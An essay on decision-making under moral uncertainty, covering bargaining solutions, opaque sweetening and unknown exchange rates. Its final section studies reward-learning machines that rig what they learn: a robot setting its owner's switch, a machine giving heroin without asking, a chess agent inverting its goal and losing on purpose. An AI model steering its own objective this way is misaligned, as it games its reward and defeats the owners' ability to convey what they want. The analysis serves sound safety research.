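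The disagreement point is another problem, because no real negotiation determines it. It could be the worst score on each objective, the result of doing nothing, or a lottery that picks the best option for each objective with a probability equal to the credence in that objective. In another of their examples, Abdullah is choosing between grant applications. He has some credence in a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and some in one that counts only humans. Cash transfers to poor communities score 10 on both, leaflets promoting veganism score 20 on the first and 0 on the second, and eradicating a local disease scores 15 and 9.

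Suppose his credences are equal and the disagreement point is the worst score on each theory, 10 and 0. Eradicating the disease has the largest product, 5 × 9 = 45, and the other two products are zero. (Taking the square root, as the formula requires, doesn't change the order.) Then a fourth application arrives, to inject rats with random chemicals for migraine research. It scores −50 and 0, and these become the new disagreement point. Cash transfers now have a product of 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for eradicating the disease, so adding a dominated application has changed which grant wins. Equalising ranges causes the same switch. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest calculating the disagreement point, or the range, only from undominated options.

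The disagreement point can also give great influence to an objective with little credence. Suppose R1 has credence 0.99 and R2 has 0.01. Option a scores 1 on R1 and 0 on R2, while option b scores 0 on R1 and 1 on R2. If the disagreement point is −1,000 on R1 and −0.1 on R2, the agent should choose b, because disagreement is so bad on R1 that R1's bargaining position is weak.

Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of C_i(a) − d_i. The agent therefore hedges as Edith did, by calculating each objective's expected score before applying a curve. This can lead her to split a charitable budget between two causes, which many people find attractive. But if the value of giving to each cause rises in proportion to the money, she is equally happy to let a weighted coin decide which cause gets everything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people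 who want to split their giving would accept the coin, and tentatively prefer maximising expected value.

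## What if the objectives cannot be compared, or their relative scale is unknown?

An agent who adds up scores needs a rate for exchanging points on R1 for points on R2, and she may not have one. There may be no correct rate. Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, asks how many rabbits' lives it would be worth sacrificing to abolish the common cold, and doubts that there is an answer. In that case, the agent can look for options that win at every rate she finds acceptable. Or there may be a correct rate that she does not know. She may then want to average over the possible rates, but the average depends on the unit she calculates in.

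Call a set of weights admissible if nothing the agent believes rules it out. Option a beats option b for all admissible weights if

Σ_i w_i P(i) [C_i(a) − C_i(b)] > 0 for every admissible set of weights.

When all positive weights are admissible, requiring an option to be better at every admissible weight amounts to the weaker form of conditional ex ante dominance. When the agent can rule out some weights, more options meet the requirement. Suppose she has credence 1/2 in each objective and is sure only that a point on R2 is worth between 1/4 and 4 points on R1. An option that gains 10 points on R1 and loses 2 on R2 does not dominate the status quo, but it is better at every admissible weight, because the loss is worth at most 8 points on R1. If it lost 5 points on R2, the loss could be worth anything from 1.25 to 20 points on R1, so neither the option nor the status quo would be better at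 every admissible weight.

### Two boxes and a bonus

An agent who ranks options only when all admissible weights agree has incomplete preferences. For some pairs, she neither prefers one option nor finds them equally good. A small improvement to one option does not then give her a preference, as with Riedener's musician and lawyer. Hare (2010) describes this as the mark of such an attitude in *Take the sugar*.

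Hare's puzzle, known as opaque sweetening, adds uncertainty. Suppose you cannot rank two prizes. A coin toss decides which prize goes in which of two closed boxes, and someone adds a dollar to one of the boxes. You can see which box gets the dollar but not which prize is in it. The puzzle is whether you must take the box with the dollar.

To adapt the puzzle to objectives, let outcome x score 1 on R1 and 0 on R2, and let outcome y score 0 on R1 and 1 on R2. If the coin lands heads, x goes in the left box and y in the right. If it lands tails, they swap boxes. The left box also holds a bonus worth 0.1 on each objective.

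| Option | Heads: scores on R1 and R2 | Tails: scores on R1 and R2 | Expected score on each objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left box | 1.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Right box | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |

Before the agent learns how the coin landed, the left box has the higher expected value on both objectives. It is therefore better under any positive weights, by 0.1 × [w_1 P(1) + w_2 P(2)]. But if the coin landed heads, the left box is better by 1.1 on R1 and worse by 0.9 on R2, and if it landed tails, it is worse by 0.9 on R1 and better by 1.1 on R2. An agent with no exchange rate between the objectives therefore prefers the left box now, although she knows that she would have no preference if she saw how the coin landed.

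The agreement also depends on the coin being nearly fair. If x is in the left box with probability p, the left box is better under R1 only when p is above 0.45, and better under R2 only when p is below 0.55.

### The case for the left box

In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield report Hare's argument that the agent should take the left box because she knows of something in its favour, the bonus, and of nothing that favours the right box over it. Hare also compares the puzzle with a simpler one, in which there is only one box, a coin toss has put x or y in it, and the agent can take it with or without the bonus. She should obviously take the bonus. She is then choosing between an even chance of x or y with the bonus and the same chance without it, which is what the two boxes offer. If only the possible outcomes and their probabilities matter,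 she should also take the left box in the original puzzle.

This reasoning led Hare to prospectism, which permits an option if and only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one way of completing the agent's preferences. The right box has a lower expected utility on every completion, so prospectism forbids it. Bader (2017) reaches the same verdict through stochastic dominance in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for any outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome a higher chance.

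In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) try to derive the verdict from principles that an opponent is likely to accept. Their argument uses an apple, an orange, some poison and three equally likely states.

| Gamble | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| G2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| G3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
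| G4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

G1 and G2 differ only in whether the apple comes in the first state and the poison in the third, or the reverse. An apple is better than poison in every respect, so the two are easy to compare, and the agent should not mind which state brings which. G3 similarly swaps the orange and the poison in G2, and G4 swaps the apple and the poison in G3. By transitivity, she should be indifferent between G1 and G4. By the sure-thing principle, she can ignore the third state, where G1 and G4 have the same result. In the other two states, both give an even chance of an apple or an orange, with the states reversed, and she must be indifferent between these two versions even if she cannot compare apples with oranges. Adding a bonus to one version should then make her prefer it.

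### The case for taking either box

Hare also gives arguments on the other side. If the agent could look inside the boxes, she would have no preference between them and would think it permissible to take either. It seems she may defer to this better-informed version of herself.

Bales and colleagues defend Competitiveness, the principle that an option is permissible if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than the outcome of any alternative. What is in the right box is never worse than what is in the left box, so the agent may take the right box.

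Schoenfield argues that expected value is only a means of obtaining value, so a theory should not require you to choose the option with the higher expected value when you are certain that it will not produce a better result. Suppose you have money to give to either a free-meals programme or a school arts programme, and neither result would be better than the other, nor would they be equally good. One programme's office is to the east and the other's is to the west, but you have forgotten which is which. Then you notice a traveller walking east with a heavy case, whom you could help with a lift. Every way of assigning values gives going east the higher expected value, because the lift adds something whichever office is there. But you know that going east will not produce a better result than going west, because the lift is too small a benefit to decide between the programmes.

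Schoenfield rejects Unanimity, a more general form of dominance for all admissible weights. Unanimity requires the agent to choose an option whenever it has the higher expected value under every admissible combination of values and credences.

Bales and colleagues also reply to Hare's point about reasons. In their example, a charity helps someone whose house has burnt down by tossing a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual-clothes shop. The right-hand box also holds a dollar. If the casual voucher went in the left-hand box, both boxes also hold a suit. The best outcome by far is a suit with the casual voucher, and only the left-hand box can provide it. But counting reasons item by item favours the right-hand box, because each voucher and the suit might be in either box, while only the right-hand box has the dollar. This is a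 good objection to Hare's argument from reasons, but it does not affect the comparison of 0.6 with 0.5, because each objective scores whole outcomes and can give the suit and casual clothes their full value together.

The argument from full information also has a weakness. Francis and Gustafsson consider an agent who may bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. She knows that with full information she would prefer one of the bets to not betting, but at poor odds she should still decline both. They also point out that an agent should be indifferent between a bonus that comes on heads and the same bonus on tails, though she will certainly not be indifferent once she has seen the coin. So an agent cannot always adopt an attitude just because she knows she would have it with full information, and a defender of the right box has to explain why a lack of preference is different.

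Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, shows exactly where the two camps part. Four principles are inconsistent for anyone whose preferences have gaps of this kind:

- If two options offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities, the agent should be indifferent between them.
- If one option has a better outcome in every state, she should prefer it.
- If she prefers a to b and is indifferent between b and c, she should prefer a to c.
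- If an option's outcome is never worse than another's, she need not prefer the other.

By the first principle, the left box without its bonus is exactly as good as the right box. By the second, it is worse than the left box with the bonus. By the third, the left box with the bonus is therefore better than the right box, which contradicts the fourth. Hare and Bader keep the first principle, while Schoenfield and Bales et al. keep something like the fourth.

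### When only one objective is correct

The case for the right box is weaker when the agent is unsure which objective is correct than when she cares about both. Schoenfield's argument applies to someone who is certain that neither option will produce more value. An agent who believes that exactly one of R1 and R2 is correct is certain that one box will produce more value, because one will score higher on the correct objective. Schoenfield explicitly assumes that the agent knows the facts about value and leaves moral uncertainty aside.

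If R1 is correct, the left box offers an even chance of 1.1 or 0.1 and the right box an even chance of 1 or 0. All four outcomes are comparable, and the left box is plainly the better gamble. The same is true if R2 is correct. If the agent knew both the result of the toss and the correct objective, she would always have a preference. When she has seen only the coin, she has none, because she does not know which objective is correct and has no rate for weighing the two possible losses against each other. That is a poor reason to give up a gamble that is better whichever objective is correct.

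Schoenfield's argument still holds for an agent who values both objectives, like a donor who cares about both meals and art. It may also apply if it is indeterminate which objective is correct, so that even a complete description of the facts would not settle the question. Schoenfield notes that dominance for all admissible weights would then make it determinately true that the agent should take the left box, although neither box determinately holds the better outcome.

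Doody's second case is harder for defenders of the left box. Suppose the agent can either give up 0.01 on both objectives to receive the left box outright, or roll a die and give up nothing. On a 1 she receives the right box, and on any other number she receives the left box with its full bonus. Five times in six, rolling the die is better on both objectives, and otherwise the objectives disagree. Rolling therefore never turns out worse for an agent without an exchange rate, and it very likely turns out better. But taking the left box outright has an expected score of 0.59 on each objective, while rolling has 5/6 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 0.5, or about 0.583. In a version with holidays and dollars, Doody derives the requirement to pay from principles that avoid comparing outcomes across states, and concludes that anyone who accepts this requirement must explain why rolling the die seems permissible.

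An agent with two rival hypotheses can give an explanation. If R1 is correct and she rolls a 1, she loses 1.09 if the coin landed heads and gains 0.91 if it landed tails, an average loss of 0.09. A one-in-six chance of this loss outweighs a five-in-six chance of saving 0.01. The calculation for R2 is the same. Treating the case where the objectives disagree as neutral would ignore this average loss, even though it occurs whichever objective is correct.

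Gaps in her preferences can still leave her worse off after a series of choices. Suppose she holds x with the bonus, which scores 1.1 and 0.1 on the two objectives. She may exchange it for y, which scores 0 and 1, because the objectives disagree about the trade. She may then exchange y for x without the bonus, for the same reason. She ends up with 1 and 0, which is worse on both objectives than what she started with. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, argues that agents can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over a sequence, though the link between preference and permission is then subtler than most decision theorists assume.

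One remedy is to require that a single set of admissible weights support all her choices. Weights support the first exchange only if R2's credence times its weight is at least 1.1/0.9 times R1's, and the second only if R1's is at least as large as R2's, so no set of weights supports both. The drawback is that she must remember her earlier choices and let them limit her later ones, even though making those choices did not make the weights behind them correct.

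### "Not worse" and "at least as good"

So far R1 and R2 have each ranked every outcome, but an objective may be unable to compare some outcomes, and then the wording of the dominance principle matters. Under the usual Strong Pareto principle, an option is better if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Many writers replace "at least as good" with "not worse". The two phrases are interchangeable when every pair of options is comparable, but if two options cannot be compared, neither is worse than the other and neither is at least as good. Hedden, in *Parity and Pareto*, calls the "not worse" version Super-Strong Pareto and rejects it because it makes betterness cyclic.

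Suppose that each option gets a mark of P+, P or Q on each of three objectives. On every objective, P+ is better than P, but Q cannot be compared with either.

| Option | Mark on R1 | Mark on R2 | Mark on R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | P+ | Q | P |
| b | P | P+ | Q |
| c | Q | P | P+ |

Option a is better than b on R1 and not worse on R2 or R3, where the marks are incomparable. In the same way, b is better than c on R2 and not worse elsewhere, and c is better than a on R3 and not worse elsewhere. Super-Strong Pareto therefore ranks a above b, b above c and c above a. Francis and Gustafsson use this pattern for gambles, with three equally likely states in place of the objectives. The pattern also resembles MacAskill's cycle of three theories.

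With "at least as good" there is no cycle, because Q is not at least as good as P. Ranking options only when all admissible weights and scoring functions agree also avoids the cycle, because if every function puts a above b and b above c, every function puts a above c.

Hedden argues that several influential arguments about population ethics, collective action, and choice under parity and uncertainty are unsound because they rely on Super-Strong Pareto. The finding also counts against a stronger principle that Bales and colleagues find plausible, which requires an agent to choose a competitive option when only some options are competitive. If offered the three gambles in pairs, she would have to choose each over the next and the last over the first. The finding does not undermine Competitiveness itself, which only permits choices and never ranks one option above another.

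### When a correct rate exists but is unknown

Now suppose there is a correct exchange rate, and the agent has credence 1/2 that one unit of R2 is worth 4 units of R1 and credence 1/2 that it is worth 1/4 of a unit. The expected worth of a unit of R2 is then 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 2.125 units of R1, which seems to show that she should prefer a gain of one unit on R2 to a gain of one unit on R1. But a unit of R1 is worth 1/4 of a unit of R2 in the first case and 4 units in the second, so its expected worth is 2.125 units of R2. The same reasoning therefore seems to show that she should prefer the gain on R1.

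This resembles the two-envelope puzzle. Someone puts an amount of money in one envelope and twice as much in another, then shuffles them. You take one and call the amount in it x. The other holds either 2x or x/2, which average 1.25x, so it seems that you should switch, and then switch back for the same reason. Ackermans (2025) finds that paradoxical arguments of this kind fail because they make a formal mistake such as equivocation, use an invalid decision rule, or ignore uncertainty about a unit of measurement or variation in it. Here the unit is x, and it varies. If the envelopes hold $10 and $20, x is $10 when switching doubles your money and $20 when switching halves it. You either gain $10 or lose $10, so switching is worth nothing on average.

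Dollars provide a fixed unit for the envelopes. For the objectives, the agent needs to know how much a unit of R1 is worth under one hypothesis relative to its worth under the other. If it is worth 1 when R2's unit is larger and k when R1's unit is larger, then a unit of R2 is worth 4 in the first case and k/4 in the second. If her credences in the two objectives are equal and do not depend on the rate, she should compare (1 + k)/2 with (4 + k/4)/2.

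| Assumption | Value of k | Expected worth of a unit of R1 | Expected worth of a unit of R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's unit is worth the same either way | 1 | 1 | 2.125 |
| Neither objective's unit is fixed | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| R2's unit is worth the same either way | 16 | 8.5 | 4 |

The gain on R1 is better than the gain on R2 if k is above 4 and worse if k is below 4. Her credences about the exchange rate give her no information about k, so they cannot settle the choice.

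Switching does not dominate, even though, whichever gain she starts with, the other seems better in the unit she started with. Dominance requires the same option to be better in every case, but R2's gain is better in one unit and R1's is better in the other.

An option can have a positive expected value in both units without dominating. Suppose an option gains 1 unit on R1 and loses 0.4 on R2, and a unit of R2 is equally likely to be worth 4 units of R1 or 1/4 of a unit. The option's expected value is 1 − 0.4 × 2.125 = 0.15 in units of R1 and 2.125 − 0.4 = 1.725 in units of R2. But it is worse on R2, and if a unit of R2 is worth 4 units of R1, its total value is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. Its expected value can also be negative on a third scale. If everything matters half as much when R1's unit is the larger one, the expected value is [−0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.1)]/2 = −0.075.

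By contrast, the option that gains 10 points on R1 and loses 2 on R2 is better at both rates. It therefore has a positive expected value whatever k is, so the agent can choose it without a common unit.

### Proposed solutions

Brian Tomasik, on the website Reducing Suffering, discusses a choice between sparing one human and sparing two elephants from pain. In the example, an elephant's brain has a quarter as many neurons as a human's, a simplified figure that Tomasik notes is out of date. You think it equally likely that humans and elephants count the same and that they count in proportion to their neurons. Helping the elephants is then worth either 2 or 1/2 times as much as helping the human, an average of 1.25. Helping the human is worth either 1/2 or 2 times as much as helping the elephants, which also averages 1.25.

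Tomasik thinks the problem has a solution if the uncertainty is factual. For example, you might know that happiness consists in the activity of certain neurons, and have measured it in humans but not in elephants. The human's happiness is then 1 unit in either case and the two elephants' together is 2 or 1/2, so the elephants have the higher expected total. If the uncertainty is moral, there are two scoring functions, and multiplying one of them by 1,000 does not change how it ranks the options. The expected value of creating one happy human is 1 and that of creating two happy elephants is 1.25, but these become 500.5 and 251 if the function that favours humans is multiplied by 1,000.

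The same difficulty arises for two views that weigh happiness and suffering differently. In another of Tomasik's examples, Jim has a happy childhood and then dies painfully of cancer at 23. A traditional utilitarian scores his happiness at 10 and his suffering at −1. A negative utilitarian, who gives suffering more weight, thinks the suffering outweighs the happiness by ten to one. If both score the happiness at 10, the negative utilitarian scores the suffering at −100, and with equal credence in each view, Jim's life has an expected value of −40.5. If both score the suffering at −1, the negative utilitarian scores the happiness at 0.1, and the expected value is 4.05.

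Tomasik would rather avoid the average. An agent could imagine a parliament with a faction for each view, where the factions bargain over how to divide her resources between their favourite projects. This needs no exchange rate, but the result again depends on the disagreement point and on how the agent groups her choices. She also cannot divide her resources in a case like the elephants', where she can press only one button. If she instead equalises the ranges of the two views, she is indifferent between the buttons. But Tomasik objects that equalising ranges would probably favour selfishness for someone unsure whether only her own welfare counts or all animals' welfare does, because she can move her own welfare towards its maximum much more easily.

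Others fix a common unit by giving an experience a person knows directly, such as the pain of stubbing a toe, the same value on every hypothesis. She then treats all her uncertainty as uncertainty about other beings. The answer can then depend on who is asking. In Tomasik's case, a human would fix the value of human pain and help the elephants, but an elephant with the same credences about the ratio would fix the value of elephant pain and help the human. The method also assumes that knowing how a pain feels settles how much it matters. But a view on which larger brains count for more could mean that human pain matters more than she thought, not that elephant pain matters less. Finally, the method gives no exchange rate between objectives that share no experience, such as one about pain and one about lying.

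The seriousness of the problem depends partly on whether the uncertainty in a calculation is factual or moral. The Moral Weights Project, by the research group Rethink Priorities, estimates how much welfare different species can have. In *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, Shiller (2024), drawing on discussions with Michael St. Jules and others, argues that Tomasik's worry does not apply to the project's method. Averaging over factual hypotheses about one kind of welfare is legitimate if a unit of that welfare has the same value under all of them. But the result then holds only for someone who accepts that common unit, and the moral uncertainty about whether to accept it remains.

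### When the scale depends on the state

An unknown rate can also undermine dominance itself. The proof that conditional ex ante dominance is valid assumed that each objective's weight is the same in all states. Suppose a friend who knows the correct rate replaces the coin flip and chooses which prize goes in which box. If a unit of R2 is worth 4 units of R1, the friend puts y in the right box and x in the left. If a unit of R1 is worth 4 units of R2, the friend puts x in the right box and y in the left. The bonus of 0.1 still goes in the left box.

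The agent has credence 1/2 in each rate and in each objective, and the rate is not evidence about which objective is correct. Her conditional expected scores are therefore the same as before, 0.6 for the left box and 0.5 for the right on both objectives. But the right box always holds a point on the objective with the larger unit. If R2's unit is larger, the left box is worth 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.75 in units of R1, and the right box is worth 0.5 × 4 × 1 = 2. If R1's unit is larger, the values are the same in units of R2. The right box is therefore better at either rate, although the left box has the higher expected score on both objectives.

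The agent's mistake is to average R1's scores over two states without allowing for what each state implies about R1's importance. Heloise would make the same mistake if she used her overall credences for the angel's box. The agent can correct it by treating each combination of an objective and a scale as a separate objective. If R1 is correct and its unit is the larger, the right box scores 1 and the left box 0.1, so the left box no longer dominates. If, given the objective, the state is no evidence about the scale, this refinement changes nothing, and an agent who does not know the rate can still rely on dominance.

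## What if the agent's actions affect which objective it learns?

The proof that conditional ex ante dominance is valid assumed that the agent's credences in the objectives are the same whichever option she takes. This assumption can fail for a machine that learns what people want while acting on what it has learned so far. *Rigged reward learning* describes a household robot that can tidy or cook, with a switch for its owner to choose between the two. If cooking earns more reward, the robot may set the switch to "cook" itself. It will then score well on the objective it has "learned" without finding out what its owner wanted.

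*Cake or death* describes a related machine that asks only certain questions, so that it ends up with an objective that is easy to satisfy. *Cake or death* proposes a remedy called "conservation of expected correctness", which requires that the probability the machine expects to assign to each objective not depend on what the machine does. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) traces such manipulation to a conflict between learning future values and following current ones. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops these ideas into a general theory and connects them to dominance. It shows that a machine that can steer its own learning may choose an option that is certain to be worse on every objective it might learn.

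### Asking a parent

The main example is a child who is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor. The banker objective, R_B, scores 10 whatever happens, and the doctor objective, R_D, scores 1, because success in banking is assumed to be easier. The child will ask one parent which career to pursue and treat the answer as final.

Let a history h be a complete record of what an agent does and observes, and let a policy π be a rule for choosing each action in the light of the history so far. A reward-learning process is a rule that gives each objective i a probability P(i | h) at the end of each history. The value of a policy is

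V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_i P(i | h) R_i(h).

The agent therefore scores each history by the objective it has learned by the end of it. For the child, P(R_B | h) is 1 if the parent she asked said "banker" and 0 if that parent said "doctor".

To find out whether an agent can steer its learning, we average the objectives it might learn under a given policy, weighting each by its probability:

Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_i P(i | h) R_i.

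This average is itself a way of scoring histories. A process is unriggable if the average is the same under every policy, both at the start and from any later point, and riggable otherwise. With two different objectives, being unriggable means the agent cannot change the expected probability of either one.

A process is uninfluenceable if learning the objective amounts to learning facts about the world that the agent cannot change. Let μ be an environment, a full account of how the world would respond to anything the agent did. The process is uninfluenceable if there are probabilities P(i | μ) for the objectives in each environment such that, for every history,

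P(i | h) = Σ_μ P(i | μ) P(μ | h).

The child's process can be any of the three kinds, depending on what she believes about her parents, even if her rule for learning from answers stays the same.

| What the child believes | Chance of learning R_B from her mother | Chance of learning R_B from her father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her parents agree, and are equally likely to favour either career | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
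| Each parent is equally likely to favour either career, independently of the other | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

In the first case, the correct career is already settled and either parent can reveal it, whereas in the third, the child's choice of which parent to ask determines her objective.

In the second case, suppose the environment is one in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks her mother, she becomes certain of R_B without knowing what her father would have said, so R_B must be correct in this environment. But if she asks her father instead, the same reasoning implies that R_D is correct in the same environment. So no fact about the environment can settle her objective, even though she cannot push it in either direction on average.

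*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* argues that this second kind of process is fragile. It is unriggable only because the child considers the two possible disagreements equally likely. If she finds her mother's diary and learns that her mother probably favours banking, asking her mother becomes more likely than asking her father to lead to R_B, and the process becomes riggable. An uninfluenceable process stays unriggable after such discoveries, because any news about the correct career changes what the child expects from both parents equally.

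Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same observations and the same average objective after each history, and therefore the same best policies. The counterpart may need a different set of environments. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* builds one for the second child by adding a ghost. The ghost has already decided which career is right, and will possess whichever parent the child asks and give its own answer. She still has an even chance of hearing either answer from either parent, but both parents would now give the same answer.

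### Paying to learn the easier objective

Now suppose that the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother costs 1 point on both objectives.

| Action | Score on R_B | Score on R_D | Objective learned | Score on the objective learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | R_B | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | R_D | 1 |

Asking the father scores one point higher than asking the mother on both objectives, and the child knows exactly what will happen. She still asks her mother, because that scores 9 on the objective she would learn from her mother, while asking her father scores 1 on the objective she would learn from him. As in Simpson's paradox, the reversal occurs because the two options put different weights on the objectives.

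A comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives a more alarming version. A machine can give a person heroin or first ask whether the person wants it. If it gives the heroin, it will see the person's ecstasy and learn an objective that scores giving heroin at 5 and asking at 7. If it asks, the person will say no, and it will learn an objective that scores giving heroin at −1 and asking at 1. Asking scores 2 points higher on either objective, but the machine gives the heroin because it scores each action by the objective that action leads it to learn, which is 5 for giving heroin and 1 for asking.

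The child's choice also depends on where each objective's zero is, as the firefighting robot's did. Armstrong and colleagues don't say this, but it follows from their formula. If we subtract 9 from every score on R_B, asking the mother scores 0 on R_B and asking the father scores 1. Asking the father still scores one point higher on both objectives. But the child now compares 0 on R_B with 1 on R_D, so she asks her father instead.

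More generally, let P(i | π) be the probability that the agent will learn objective i under policy π. Adding a constant c_i to every score on each objective changes the value of π by

Σ_i c_i P(i | π).

If P(i | π) is the same for every policy, this sum is also the same, so the constants cannot affect the choice. If the agent can change those probabilities, raising an objective's scores by a constant favours policies that make that objective more likely.

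Such an agent therefore has to compare levels between objectives as well as units. Besides knowing that a point on R_B matters as much as a point on R_D, the child must know whether a score of 9 as a banker is better or worse than a score of 1 as a doctor. The constants in Riedener's theorem, which could be ignored while the credences stayed the same, now matter. Riedener could argue only that prospects with different credences are conceivable, but a machine with a riggable learning process actually chooses between them, at least by its own way of scoring.

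### When can the agent avoid a certain loss?

Armstrong and colleagues say that policy A sacrifices reward with certainty to policy B if, on every objective the agent might learn, every history possible under B scores higher than every history possible under A. This is superdominance, the strongest of the dominance relations defined earlier. They state in Proposition 6 that an agent that maximises V and has an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty.

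The proof is simplest when the agent cannot change the probability of any objective. Suppose policy a superdominates policy b. For each objective i, we can choose a number g_i that is below every score possible under a and above every score possible under b. Then

V(a) > Σ_i P(i | a) g_i and V(b) < Σ_i P(i | b) g_i.

Since P(i | a) equals P(i | b) for every objective, the two sums are equal, so V(a) is greater than V(b) and the agent does not choose b. The sums differ for the child who pays to ask her mother, because one policy leads to R_B and the other to R_D.

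Every uninfluenceable process meets this condition, as does every unriggable process with two objectives. But the paper's definition of unriggable fixes only the average objective. With three or more objectives, an agent may be able to change which ones it learns without changing the average, and the proposition can fail. Suppose an agent goes left or right and then sees the result of a fair coin toss.

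| History | Objective learned | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, heads | R1 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Left, tails | R3 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Right, heads | R2 | 11 | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Right, tails | R4 | 11 | 16 | 11 | 6 |

If the machine goes left, it learns R1 or R3 with equal chances, and if it goes right, it learns R2 or R4 with equal chances. In every row, R1 + R3 equals R2 + R4, so the average objective is the same either way and the process is unriggable. Going right beats going left on all four objectives. But the machine goes left, because it expects 10 on the objective it will learn there and only 6 on the one it will learn if it goes right. The published proof assumes that thresholds like g_i can be averaged in the same way as the objectives, which here would require g_1 + g_3 to equal g_2 + g_4. But g_1 and g_3 must each lie between 10 and 11, and g_2 and g_4 between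 5 and 6, so the first sum is above 20 and the second is below 12. The safe requirement is the older one from *Cake or death*, that the agent's actions must not change the expected probability of any objective.

By Theorem 7, every riggable process has a relabelling of the objectives under which the agent sacrifices reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each objective with another and preserves weighted averages, so the average of two objectives becomes the average of their replacements.

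To prove it, Armstrong and colleagues find the last point at which two actions lead to different average objectives. They replace the objectives with new ones on which the second action always scores exactly one point more than the first, and everything else scores 0. Because the two average objectives differ, they can choose the replacements so that the first action scores 1 on the average objective it leads to, and the second scores 0 on the one it leads to. For the child whose parents disagree, the replacement for R_B could score asking the mother at 1 and asking the father at 2, and the replacement for R_D could score them at −1 and 0. She would ask her mother and get 1, although asking her father scores higher on both replacements.

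The replacements may have nothing to do with careers, so the theorem does not imply that every machine with a riggable process will waste reward. If asking either parent carries no penalty, the child loses nothing by asking her mother. The theorem shows that the learning process itself does not prevent a certain loss, and whether the agent accepts one depends on the particular scores. The paper also states the converse, that an unriggable process never leads to a certain loss under any relabelling. The converse relies on Proposition 6 and needs the same stronger condition.

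### Throwing the game

An agent can still gain by manipulating an unriggable process. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss will decide which colour a machine plays in a game of chess, and its objective will be for that colour to win. Before the toss, the machine can choose to invert the objective, so that it earns 1 if its opponent wins. Each objective has probability 1/2 whether or not the machine inverts it, so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the machine inverts its objective and loses on purpose.

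Adding a cost shows how little Proposition 6 rules out. Suppose the machine has an even chance of winning when it tries to, ignoring draws, and that inverting costs 0.05 on both objectives. The paper does not work through this case, but its formula gives these expected scores:

| Plan | "White should win" | "Black should win" | Objective learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the objective and try to win | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
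| Invert the objective and lose on purpose | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

If the machine inverts and always loses, White wins half the time, because the machine plays Black half the time. The expected score on each objective is therefore 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. Keeping the objective is better on both objectives, so it has ex ante dominance by overall credences. The machine still inverts, because its expected score on the objective it will learn is 0.95. This does not contradict Proposition 6, because inverting is not certain to be worse. Inverting can score 0.95 on a given objective, while trying to win can score 0.

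The proposition does not rule this out, because the same figures can also describe a sensible choice. Suppose a referee has already decided which colour ought to win, and the machine does not know which. It can play that colour, or give up 0.05 to play the other one. If it plays the other colour, it can lose on purpose and make the right side win every time. Here the machine serves a fixed objective that it cannot influence, and giving up the 0.05 is plainly the better plan.

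The two stories have the same actions, observations and scores, and the machine assigns the same probability to each objective after every history. Paying still has a lower expected score on both objectives, calculated with overall credences. The referee's version is the uninfluenceable counterpart whose existence the paper's theorem guarantees. But if the coin was meant to determine which side the machine should help, a machine that inverts earns −0.05 on the correct objective, while one that tries to win earns 0.5 on average. So whether violating dominance is a fault depends on what makes an objective correct, which the machine's scores do not determine.

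### Revealing an objective and determining one

*Why we want unbiased learning processes* contains a note on the same difficulty. An agent can either do nothing or check which of two objectives is correct and then maximise that one at the expense of the other. Checking can have a lower expected score than doing nothing on both objectives and still be the right choice, because the losses occur only on whichever objective turns out to be incorrect.

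The robot with the switch illustrates how this differs from manipulation. Suppose the owner is equally likely to want tidying or cooking. Each task scores 1 on the matching objective and −2 on the other, and doing nothing scores 0 on both. The robot can either ask the owner or set the switch by tossing a coin.

| Plan | Expected score on each objective, by overall credences | Score on the objective the switch shows | Expected score on what the owner wants |
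|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the owner, set the switch to match and obey it | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin, set the switch to match and obey it | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

Asking and tossing a coin look identical in the first two columns, but asking reveals what the owner wants, while tossing a coin only determines what the robot will count as success. Asking therefore helps whichever objective is correct, just as opening the angel's box would have done good whichever theory was true.

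The last column uses the robot's credences on the supposition that a given objective is the one the owner wants. On either supposition, asking scores 1, doing nothing scores 0 and the coin scores −0.5, so conditional ex ante dominance gives the right order. This test works only if "correct" means "what the owner wants" rather than "what the switch will show". If the robot supposed instead that the switch will show "cook", the coin would also score 1. The designer of a learning machine has to choose between these meanings, because the signals the machine receives may be its only evidence of what its owner wants.

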